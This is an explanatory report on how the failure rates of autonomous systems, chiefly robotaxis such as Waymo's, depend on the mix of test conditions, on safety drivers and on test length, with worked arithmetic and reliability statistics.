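# Testing autonomous systems under varied conditions: why measured failure rates can be too low

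## What does a failure rate for an autonomous system measure?

The failure rate of an autonomous system is the number of times it fails divided by the amount of use. For a driverless taxi, this is usually measured in crashes per million miles. For a guided weapon it might be misses per hundred launches, and for a software agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer) failed tasks per hundred attempts. Regulators consult these rates when deciding whether to allow a machine on the road, and makers quote them to customers. The rate depends on where the machine worked and what people chose to count, as well as on the machine itself, so one system can have several very different failure rates that are all correct.

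### Autonomous systems and the levels of driving automation

"Autonomous" has no settled meaning. A draft of the robotics vocabulary from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Another international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, applies the word only to a system that can change its own goal or domain of use without outside control. *Autonomous systems*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt, notes that this contradicts several definitions in which people set the goals. A driverless taxi, for example, would hardly count as autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989, because its passenger chooses the destination. The robotics definition is more useful for testing. Under it, an autonomous system senses its surroundings and carries out a task that people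 have set, without a person directing each step. *Autonomy*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, adds that autonomy comes in degrees, and that one measure of the degree is the range of environmental conditions a system can handle reliably.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the common vocabulary for road vehicles. It avoids "autonomous" as too loose and sorts driving automation into six levels by how driving is divided between the person and the system. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task, including responding to hazards. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, with at least several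 seconds' notice, when it develops a fault or is about to leave the conditions its maker built it for. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere, and in any weather, that a skilled human driver could.

Systems at Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance systems, and those at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). The distinction matters for any failure rate because the crash rate of a car with driver assistance measures the software and the driver together. When the car avoids a crash, either one may be responsible.

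The maker assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do. SAE International states that a system designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even when a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A million "Level 4 miles" may therefore have been driven with a person ready to brake or with an empty driver's seat, and the two are not equally good evidence.

### Failures, exposure and conditions

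Measuring a failure rate requires choosing what counts as a failure, what counts as exposure (the amount of use over which failures are counted), and which conditions the rate covers.

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. A company's small fleet of automated shuttles logs 100,000 miles in testing. Staff drive 20,000 of those miles by hand, between the depot and the test area. The system drives the other 80,000, of which 72,000 are in dry weather and 8,000 in rain. While the system is driving, the shuttles have four crashes, two in dry weather and two in rain, and one of the four injures someone. Safety drivers take control 40 times.

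| Failure counted | Exposure | Conditions | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | All fleet miles | All | 40 |
| Any crash | Miles the system drove | All | 50 |
| Crash with injury | Miles the system drove | All | 12.5 |
| Takeover | Miles the system drove | All | 500 |
| Any crash | Miles the system drove | Dry only | 28 |
| Any crash | Miles the system drove | Rain only | 250 |

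Nobody has falsified anything in any row. The company could honestly advertise 12.5, and a critic could honestly publish 500.

Real failure rates also vary with what counts as a failure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes crash data for its driverless vehicles, which had covered 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026. Per million miles, they had 0.71 crashes with any reported injury, 0.30 with an airbag deployed in any vehicle, 0.06 with an airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle, and 0.01 with a serious injury or death. A later Waymo update puts the any-injury rate at 0.67. On each of the four measures in the March data, Waymo's estimate for human drivers on comparable streets is at least five times as high, so the favorable result does not depend on which measure is used.

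Comparing robotaxi and human crash rates is difficult because the two sets of records define a "crash" differently. Robotaxi operators in the United States must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while most human data begin with a police report. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that about 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour. Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main display partly because California's police records systematically miss minor damage, which makes the state hard to compare with others (Waymo, 2025).

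Some definitions of failure are looser. In July 2026, Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The count of zero depends on which incidents are considered notable. Engineers who test a single component may prefer to count detection failures, such as pedestrians that a camera system missed, and the natural measure of exposure is then the number of pedestrians rather than miles.

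Exposure, the denominator of a failure rate, is often missing. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US safety institute funded by insurers, companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drove or whether a human driver was aboard for those miles. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most fleets.

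### Describing the conditions

An environmental factor is any feature of the surroundings that can change how often a system fails, such as rain, glare, rough terrain, radio jamming or, for a software agent, a web page altered to mislead it. Test conditions are benign when they are easier than the conditions of use, as when a car that will be driven through the winter is tested on dry roads in daylight with clean sensors.

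A driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which its makers say it is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a system for low-speed traffic on freeways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle that stays on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the ODD of Waymo's early driverless service near Phoenix, which covered roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour at any hour, except in bad weather such as heavy rain and dust storms. An ODD usually reflects what the technology can do, though SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can also shape it.

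An ODD defines the conditions a system is designed to operate in, but not how often each one occurs. The operational profile describes the mix of conditions a system meets in use, with the share of exposure that falls in each. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers used it to run a program on the kinds of input its users would actually supply. Two shuttle fleets can have identical ODDs that include rain, even if one works in a desert city and the other on a wet coast. If the invented fleet above moved from the desert to the coast, its overall crash rate would rise even if its software stayed the same.

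Operational profiles are hard to determine even with good data. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the districts where its cars drive, since crash risk varies within a city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot fully adjust for the hour because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. The usual remedy, weighting rates by condition, requires knowing the share of mileage driven in each condition, which those averages don't show. The cities in Waymo's data have no significant snow, so its figures contain no evidence about how its cars or human drivers perform in snow.

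### Where testing takes place

Schwall and colleagues name three settings for testing: simulation, closed courses and public roads. The close equivalents for drones and munitions are simulators, test ranges and the field.

In simulation, the tester controls every condition. A pedestrian can step out at the same instant a thousand times while only the brightness of the sun changes, and nobody gets hurt. But simulated rain and people behave as their programmers modeled them, and a factor that nobody modeled cannot cause a failure. Similar caution applies to laboratory simulators with a person at the wheel, because the risks and the behavior of the driving system differ from those on real roads (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*).

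A closed-track test uses the real vehicle, including its brakes and sensors. Staff still script the encounter, using dummies and other cars, so they can repeat it fairly closely. They cannot control the weather unless the site can produce its own, and the only surprises in the traffic are the ones they scripted.

On public roads, unexpected conditions occur at their natural frequency and in combinations no test designer thought of. Testers can't repeat a test exactly, and they may wait a long time for a rare condition. The company still has some control because it chooses the district, season and hours. If it tests mostly in a sunny suburb, conditions will be mild even if it didn't intend to make the test easier.

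Public records cover these settings unevenly. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, says that companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. The reports behind that total exclude testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states.

### Human supervisors and takeover counts

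Road testing usually starts with a person in the vehicle who can take over. Each crash this supervisor prevents by braking in time is missing from the count, so the measured crash rate can be much lower than the rate the system would have on its own.

Schwall and colleagues estimated the size of this masking effect at Waymo. Their data covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. For the takeovers, they ran the software version the car had been using on the recorded position, speed and sensor data to compute where the car would have gone if the operator had done nothing. If that path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they modeled how the other person would have reacted, since a driver behind a slowing car would normally slow down too. The simulated contacts that remained were those the operator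 had probably prevented.

They found 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. The real contacts alone come to about 3 per million miles, and adding the simulated ones raises the figure to nearly 8. Of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag did or would have gone off, five happened only in simulation. None of the 47 contacts would be expected to cause life-threatening injury, and in nearly all of them another road user had made a mistake. The estimate depends on Waymo's own models of human reactions. These produced a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers would vary, so the true number of prevented contacts could be higher or lower.

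This distortion disappears once the supervisor leaves the vehicle, which is a good reason to give Waymo's later driverless miles more weight than supervised ones. Tesla's early robotaxi figures still have it. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after a correction for unreported crashes. The comparison is rough. Federal reports include minor bumps that police would not record, which raises Tesla's rate relative to the human one, while the monitors lower it by preventing crashes. Nobody outside the company knows how many crashes they prevented.

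Another possible measure is the number of takeovers, which California required companies to report for more than a decade. But most takeovers prevent nothing. In Schwall and colleagues' simulations, more than 99.9% led to no contact. If 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, Waymo's operators must have taken over at least 29,000 times, or about once every 210 miles. Yet *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate that any company reported in California for the same year as 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. Much of that gap probably exists because Waymo's paper counted every switch out of automated mode, while California asked only for certain safety-related ones.

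In ordinary driving, many takeovers happen without a system failure. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They kept 6,206 (38%) after excluding unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Even in these, the moment of takeover is a poor marker of danger. In 78.5% of 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the safety margin shrank further after the driver took control.

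Supervising drivers also make mistakes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes nervous drivers who take over when the system would have coped and inattentive drivers who miss real failures. Drivers' skill changes as the software changes, which makes these errors hard to filter out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that the California records did not show the type of road, and that a company trying out a new component will have more takeovers than one driving a finished system on highways. A company that tells its drivers to step in early will report more takeovers and may well have fewer crashes.

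California's new rules replace the measure with several others, including hard braking, vehicles stuck in the road, and takeovers that follow a "system failure". Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the rules to 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that commenters on the draft had argued for the system-failure measure. That measure is narrower than the old one because it covers only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. A takeover might not qualify if the car works exactly as designed but misjudges a cyclist, though the braking reports may include some of those cases.

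Three questions remain about any low failure rate from testing. How far can it fall below the failure rate in use, and how far has it done so where both are known? How do standards address this problem, whether through fixed tests or through a safety case, which is the maker's structured argument that the system is acceptably safe? Does commercial pressure to deploy early make the testing less adequate?

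## How can a low failure rate in tests understate the real one?

A company can count every failure correctly, test without a supervisor on board, and still measure a failure rate far below the one its customers will see. The overall rate is an average over many conditions, weighted by the share of exposure in each. Testing mostly in sunshine gives an accurate rate for sunshine, but if the system fails more often in rain, that rate will be too low for customers who also use it in rain.

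### The arithmetic of a mixed failure rate

Suppose the conditions fall into a few kinds. Call the share of exposure in each kind p and the failure rate there r. The overall failure rate R is then

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

The shares are the operational profile, and they add up to one.

A hypothetical delivery vehicle fails once per 100,000 km in clear weather, 6 times in rain and 40 times in fog or snow. Its maker tests it in a dry region and sells it to customers in a wetter, colder one.

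| Condition | Failures per 100,000 km | Share of test distance | Contribution in tests | Share of distance in use | Contribution in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 97% | 0.97 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Rain | 6 | 3% | 0.18 | 16% | 0.96 |
| Fog or snow | 40 | 0% | 0 | 4% | 1.60 |
| All | | 100% | **1.15** | 100% | **3.36** |

Customers see about 2.9 times as many failures per kilometer as the testers did with the same vehicle. Fog and snow make up 4% of the customers' distance but cause nearly half of their failures. Rain's contribution to the failure rate also grows, from 0.18 to 0.96, because customers drive in rain more than five times as often as the testers did.

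Changing the mix has this effect only because the three failure rates differ. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. The model would get about 13% of a user's questions wrong if nine in ten were of the easier kind, and about 41% wrong if nine in ten were of the harder kind. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly, and in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) its estimated reliability stayed fairly stable as the mix varied. These mixes are hypothetical, since nobody measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

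The formula also requires each condition to be narrow enough to have a single failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the same sum to teams of language models, groups tasks of about equal difficulty. "Rain" is a broad group by that standard. *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Stevens, Schreck and colleagues, 2019) matched 125,012 fatal crashes in the United States with radar records. Light precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash by a little under 30%, while heavy precipitation multiplied it by about 2.5. A manufacturer that tested only in drizzle could correctly estimate how much driving happens in rain and still have the wrong failure rate for it.

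An operational profile lists each of a system's operations with its probability. John Musa and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1987, as Musa recounts in *The Operational Profile* (1996). In Musa's example of a telephone service, fax calls make up 15% of the total (slides, 1999). Musa advised developers in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) to divide their effort among functions according to use. That produces a realistic average, but it leaves rare operations with few tests. If the maker of the delivery vehicle copied its customers' mix, only 4% of the test distance would fall in the weather that causes nearly half the failures.

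### The wrong mix of conditions

Waymo's expansion in San Francisco shows how far the mix of driving locations can shift. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), all at Waymo, calculated how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive. They divided the map into cells of a little over one square kilometer and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For San Francisco, this raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles.

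Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset neighborhood, where people crash less than the city average. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after the commercial launch, the human crash rate for the places Waymo served was more than 30% above the average. Streets that are dangerous for people may not be equally dangerous for software. If they are, a forecast based on Waymo's early crash rate would have been too low, unless the software improved in the meantime.

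*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates how a change in operational profile can affect the reliability of ordinary software. Faults that often cause failures show up early in testing and programmers remove them, while rare faults cause few failures. After T tests, the probability that a given fault causes a failure on the next test is therefore below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a program with N faults, the probability of a failure on the next test is below N/(eT).

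This limit holds only while the inputs keep the same mix. Bishop's example is a program with ten lines that always run, followed by one of two branches of ten lines each. If 99% of the tests take one branch but users split evenly between the two, the limit rises about 17-fold, because the rarely tested branch now runs 50 times as often. The calculation assumes that faults are equally likely in every line and that failures rise in proportion to how often the faulty lines run. Neither assumption suits a neural network, which runs largely the same code in sunshine and in fog. Bishop also cites a commercial teleswitch (a remotely controlled switch) whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly when field trials gave way to full operation.

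### Conditions that nobody sampled

If testers have tried every condition but in the wrong proportions, they can correct the overall failure rate by weighting the rate measured in each condition by that condition's share of real use. The delivery vehicle's rate can be corrected for rain this way, but the result would be uncertain because a million test kilometers would include only 30,000 in rain, with about two failures.

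Reweighting can't correct for fog and snow, because the maker has no failure rate for those conditions. The overall rate in use will be 1.76 failures per 100,000 km plus 0.04 times the unknown rate in fog and snow. The total is 1.80 if the vehicle handles fog and snow as well as clear weather, 3.36 if it fails 40 times per 100,000 km in those conditions, and 17.8 if it fails 400 times. The test results are equally compatible with all three.

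The maker may not know that a category is missing. Engineers at a desert test site, for example, might never think of road salt drying on a camera lens. If they added this condition to their test scenarios, they would still need to know how often it occurs for the formula.

### Factors that do harm only in combination

Some conditions are dangerous only in combination. For example, a car may use a camera to follow painted markings and stay in its lane. On a dry night, glass beads in the paint reflect the headlamps' light back toward the car. On a wet day, daylight makes the paint visible without the beads. On a wet night, water covers the beads and the markings can almost disappear. Gibbons reports in *Pavement Marking Visibility Requirements During Wet Night Conditions* that the markings then in use in Virginia were typically ineffective on wet nights. The Florida Department of Transportation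 describes the reflectivity of markings as a fundamental factor in how well automated vehicles' sensors perform.

A test team could drive 5,000 km on wet roads by day and 5,000 km on dry roads at night without a failure. It could then record both rain and darkness as tested, even though it had never driven on a wet road in the dark. Combined conditions can also be a problem for object detection. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case in which, with heavy rain and a partly blocked view, the system became confident of a detection dangerously late.

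Bad conditions don't always make each other worse, however. Stevens and colleagues found that precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 60% in the morning rush hour and hardly at all overnight. *Precipitation Effects on Motor Vehicle Crashes*, a study of more than 600,000 crashes in Iowa, found a similar but weaker pattern. Precipitation roughly doubled the risk in late afternoon and raised it by 30% in the early morning. These figures compare wet and dry weather at the same hour, so they don't show that night driving is safe. For human drivers, it may be heavy traffic rather than darkness that makes rain more dangerous.

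Guessing about combinations is therefore unreliable, and testing all of them is impractical, because ten factors that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Testers also can't safely estimate a combination's share of exposure by multiplying the shares of its factors. If 10% of driving is in rain and 25% is in darkness, the share in both is 2.5% only if rain is equally common by day and by night.

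### Conditions that change after testing

Even a perfect operational profile goes out of date when, for example, a company expands into a new city or its customers start using a delivery robot in winter. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes the standard advice, which is to keep counting how often each kind of condition occurs and to update its share in the profile.

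A simple running total is slow to reflect a change in conditions. Suppose the delivery vehicles have covered a million kilometers, 3% of them in rain, and the share of rain then rises to 16%. After another 100,000 km, rain still makes up only 4.2% of the running total. Pooling the counts from every vehicle updates the profile sooner, and discarding old records would too.

Counting how often each condition occurs can show that the mix of conditions has changed, but not that the failure rate under a given condition has changed. A drone might fail on one in a hundred flights under radio jamming this year and on ten in a hundred next year, because the people jamming it have become better at it. The share of flights that are jammed could stay the same. To notice the change, the operator has to record failures under each condition during service.

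### Failures that cluster

Statistical methods for estimating failure rates often assume that each use of a system is independent of the others, like tosses of a coin. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) states this assumption explicitly for software that classifies images and other inputs. The assumption doesn't hold for weather, because one storm can affect every vehicle in a city.

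Suppose 500 of the delivery vehicles work in one city and drive a total of 150,000 km a day. They have one or two failures on a clear day and 60 on a day of fog or snow, which averages to five a day over the year. An operator that hires enough recovery staff for five failures a day will have far too few in fog or snow.

Clustering also makes a test more likely to miss the bad weather entirely. Say fog or snow affects 15 days a year, or about 4%. If those days fell at random, a 30-day test would miss all of them about 27% of the time. If they arrived as five storms of three days each, the chance would be about 63%. A larger test fleet in the same city wouldn't help, because 100 vehicles would cover 100 times the distance but drive in the same 30 days of weather. Testing in several cities or over a whole year would help.

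### Comparisons with human drivers

Makers often compare their systems' crash rates with those of human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles does not make such a comparison valid unless the conditions, places and operational design domain (ODD) also match. Human crash rates include driving in storms. If a system stays parked in storms, its crash rate excludes that risk and should be compared with the human rate in the weather it does drive in.

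The mismatch can reverse a result. Suppose the delivery vehicle's failures are all crashes, and that it now stays parked in fog and snow. It crashes 1.83 times per 100,000 km in the clear weather and rain it still drives in. People in the same region crash 1.5 times per 100,000 km in clear weather, 2.5 times in rain and 8 times in fog or snow, or 1.92 times overall, so the vehicle looks slightly safer. But people crash only 1.67 times per 100,000 km in clear weather and rain combined, so the vehicle's crash rate is 10% higher than theirs in the same conditions.

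On real roads, the correction for weather may be small. In Stevens and colleagues' data, precipitation was falling 5.8% of the time and during 7.7% of fatal crashes. Leaving out that time would lower the human fatal crash rate by only about 2%, although roads that stay wet or icy afterward would add something. Snow makes more difference than rain. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV cites a Finnish study in which snow more than doubled the crash risk while rain hardly raised it, and in Iowa frozen precipitation raised the risk by as much as 3.7-fold. If a tenth of driving carried 3.7 times the normal risk, leaving it out would lower the human crash rate by about a fifth.

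Place and time can matter more, but for Waymo, ignoring them has the opposite effect. People drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but they crash two to six times as often then as they do on average. Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight, so comparing them with an all-day human average makes them look worse than they should. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) uses hourly traffic data to correct for this in four areas. It reports that Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than people would have had at the same places and times. More than half of the difference arose between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

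Nobody can yet make the equivalent correction for severe weather. Chen and colleagues note that Waymo suspends driving when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, and that no figures exist for how far people drive in such weather. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 3% of Waymo's crashes serious enough to report to the police were on wet roads, compared with 5% for people. Without mileage for each kind of weather, we can't tell from these shares whether Waymo or people handle wet roads better. Waymo's share is also based on only two crashes.

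### Tests that are harder than use

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. To find problems, engineers might run the delivery vehicle for 50% of the test distance in clear weather, 30% in rain and 20% in fog or snow. The raw failure rate would then be 10.3 per 100,000 km, about three times the rate in use. Quoting 10.3 to customers would be as misleading as quoting 1.15. With importance sampling, the engineers would weight each condition's failure rate by its real share of the distance and get 3.36, the rate in use.

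*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulation test meant to give an unbiased crash rate. Its designers adjust how often the simulated human drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crash types matches real crash statistics. If those drivers made mistakes too often, an automated vehicle would crash more in the simulator than on the road.

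A test record can also overstate the failure rate, because engineers fix the faults they find and some recorded failures therefore come from software no longer in use. A test that covers rare conditions extensively gives some protection if the pattern of use later changes. In Bishop's small program, tests that use both branches equally give a limit on the failure rate that stays the same however often users take each branch. Bishop doubts that anyone could achieve this balance in a full-sized program, where loops and shared code make it difficult.

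### When a restricted ODD justifies the low figure

A maker can defend a low failure rate by arguing that bad conditions lie outside the system's ODD. If the delivery vehicle never drives in fog or snow, their share of exposure is zero and the rate of 40 drops out of the sum. This argument is valid, but it only lowers the overall rate to 1.83, not 1.15, because customers still drive in more rain than the testers did.

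The argument also depends on the system or its operator recognizing the boundary in time. If the vehicle fails to notice a quarter of the fog and snow and keeps driving, its failure rate is 2.23. To keep the rate within 10% of 1.83, it has to avoid about 88% of the distance it would otherwise drive in fog and snow.

An operator can use the forecast to park vehicles before a big storm, but local weather is harder to avoid. Stevens and colleagues point out that readings from a weather station even a few kilometers away may not reflect the conditions at a crash site. An operator relying on the airport's readings could leave vehicles running in a cloudburst across town. A vehicle that has to judge conditions for itself must measure fog with sensors that the fog is degrading. It also needs time to respond. At 100 km/h, a Level 3 system that gives its driver ten seconds' notice travels about 280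 meters in that time, which is farther than anyone can see in dense fog.

The maker must also put the boundary in the right place. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes artificial rain at closed test sites as an important way to find it, because engineers can repeat the same downpour with real sensors in place. A rainfall limit is useful only if the vehicle or its operator can measure the rain during a trip. The best evidence that a restricted ODD works is a record from service of how often vehicles ended up outside it and how far they drove before stopping.

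## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

A test with the right mix of conditions can still be too short. Suppose the delivery vehicle's maker tests a new model in exactly the conditions its customers will meet, and it covers 100,000 km without a failure, for a measured failure rate of zero. A vehicle that fails once every 100,000 km on average would also have about a 37% chance of completing this test without a failure, so the result is only weak evidence that the new model fails less often than that.

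### The bound for a test without failures

Call the failure rate r and the distance n. If failures are independent and the rate stays constant, the probability of covering the whole distance without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a small r, this is very close to e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set that probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and r ≈ 3/n

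This rate is the 95% confidence bound. For 100,000 kilometers without a failure, it is 3 failures per 100,000 km, or about one every 33,000 km. A vehicle that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the vehicle is better than the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high failure rate was before the test.

The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which means that a part with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

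### RAND's estimates for driverless cars

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American policy research institute RAND. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

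That is the minimum, and it assumes the system kills nobody during the test. Measuring a death rate takes many more miles. The random error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. An error of 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
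|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Some sources, such as *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), give RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. The RAND report and its journal version, published later the same year as the report, include both this figure and 11 billion miles. After 5 billion miles, a system that really is 20% safer than people has only an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

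The required mileage is in the billions mostly because the improvement being tested for is small. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, and showing a large one would take far fewer than 11 billion. However, RAND's formula doesn't work for large improvements. For a system 80% safer than people, it gives about 180 million miles, which is too low because even a test with no deaths would take 275 million. The formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes as inaccurate when crashes are few. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, a test that a system 80% safer than people would pass 87% of the time.

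A system can still pass the test after a death, but it has to drive farther. The 3 in the bound becomes 4.7 with one death and 6.3 with two. *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) uses a human rate of one death per 85 million miles, so the required distance is 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. A company should choose its distance in advance. If it extends the test after each death instead, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 9% chance of passing at one of those three distances, compared with 5% if the distance is fixed.

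The human benchmark is open to dispute too. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objects that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead lowers the human rate and raises the 275 million miles to about 300 million. Another correction raises the human rate. Waymo points out that the 5.9 million crashes US police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so for a fair comparison the human rate should count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

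### Rare conditions

Suppose fog makes up 2% of driving, and a regulator wants the same assurance about fog that RAND considered for driving in general. The fleet would need to drive 275 million miles in fog without a death. If it met fog only in the course of ordinary driving, it would have to cover 13.75 billion miles in total, which would take RAND's fleet of 100 cars more than 600 years. That standard may be stricter than necessary, because human drivers probably also have more deaths per mile in fog. But even if the regulator accepted a death rate in fog ten times the overall average, the fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles of ordinary driving.

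A more realistic test might include 10,000 miles in fog. If the vehicle has no failures, the bound on its failure rate in fog is about one per 3,300 miles. A vehicle that failed once every 5,000 miles in fog, on average, would pass this test 14% of the time. The bound is too optimistic if all the miles came from one foggy morning. Engineers can collect fog miles faster with importance sampling.

If the test has the same mix of conditions as use, 275 million miles without a death bound the overall death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles, however the risk divides between fog and clear air. A maker could therefore argue that it needs no separate claim about fog, but the bound holds only while the mix stays the same. Only 5.5 million of the test miles were in fog, so the death rate in fog could be as high as 55 per 100 million miles. If the fleet moves to a region where fog makes up 10% of driving,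 the bound on its overall rate rises to about 5.5 per 100 million, five times the human rate in RAND's calculation. The cars may be much safer than that, but the test can't rule out a rate that high.

### What software engineers already knew

Software engineers had reached the same conclusion about aircraft more than twenty years before RAND did. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures in airliner systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could avoid the need for so much testing.

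Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in a memorable form. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. For an even chance of getting through a billion hours, it would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

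Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. As in Bishop's calculation, testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix lowers the failure rate by less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

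Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest standard and multiply their small failure probabilities. In experiments, the gain was much smaller, because an input that is difficult for one team's program tends to be difficult for the others too.

Cars have a much easier target than airliners. At 25 mph, the speed RAND assumes, the death rate with human drivers is one per 3.7 million hours of driving, about 270 times the rate that aviation authorities would allow. Driving the 275 million miles would take 11 million hours, which is too long for a small test fleet but feasible for several thousand robotaxis.

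### Combining road miles with earlier evidence

Makers know something about their systems before they test them on the road. Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to include that knowledge. They first specify a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and then update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini's version describes the prior with two numbers, a and b, which work like an imaginary earlier test in which the system failed a times in b hours. After a real test with x failures in t hours, the expected failure rate is (a + x)/(b + t). The formula shows when the prior largely determines the result. For example, if b is a million hours and the real test lasts a thousand, the expected rate hardly depends on the test.

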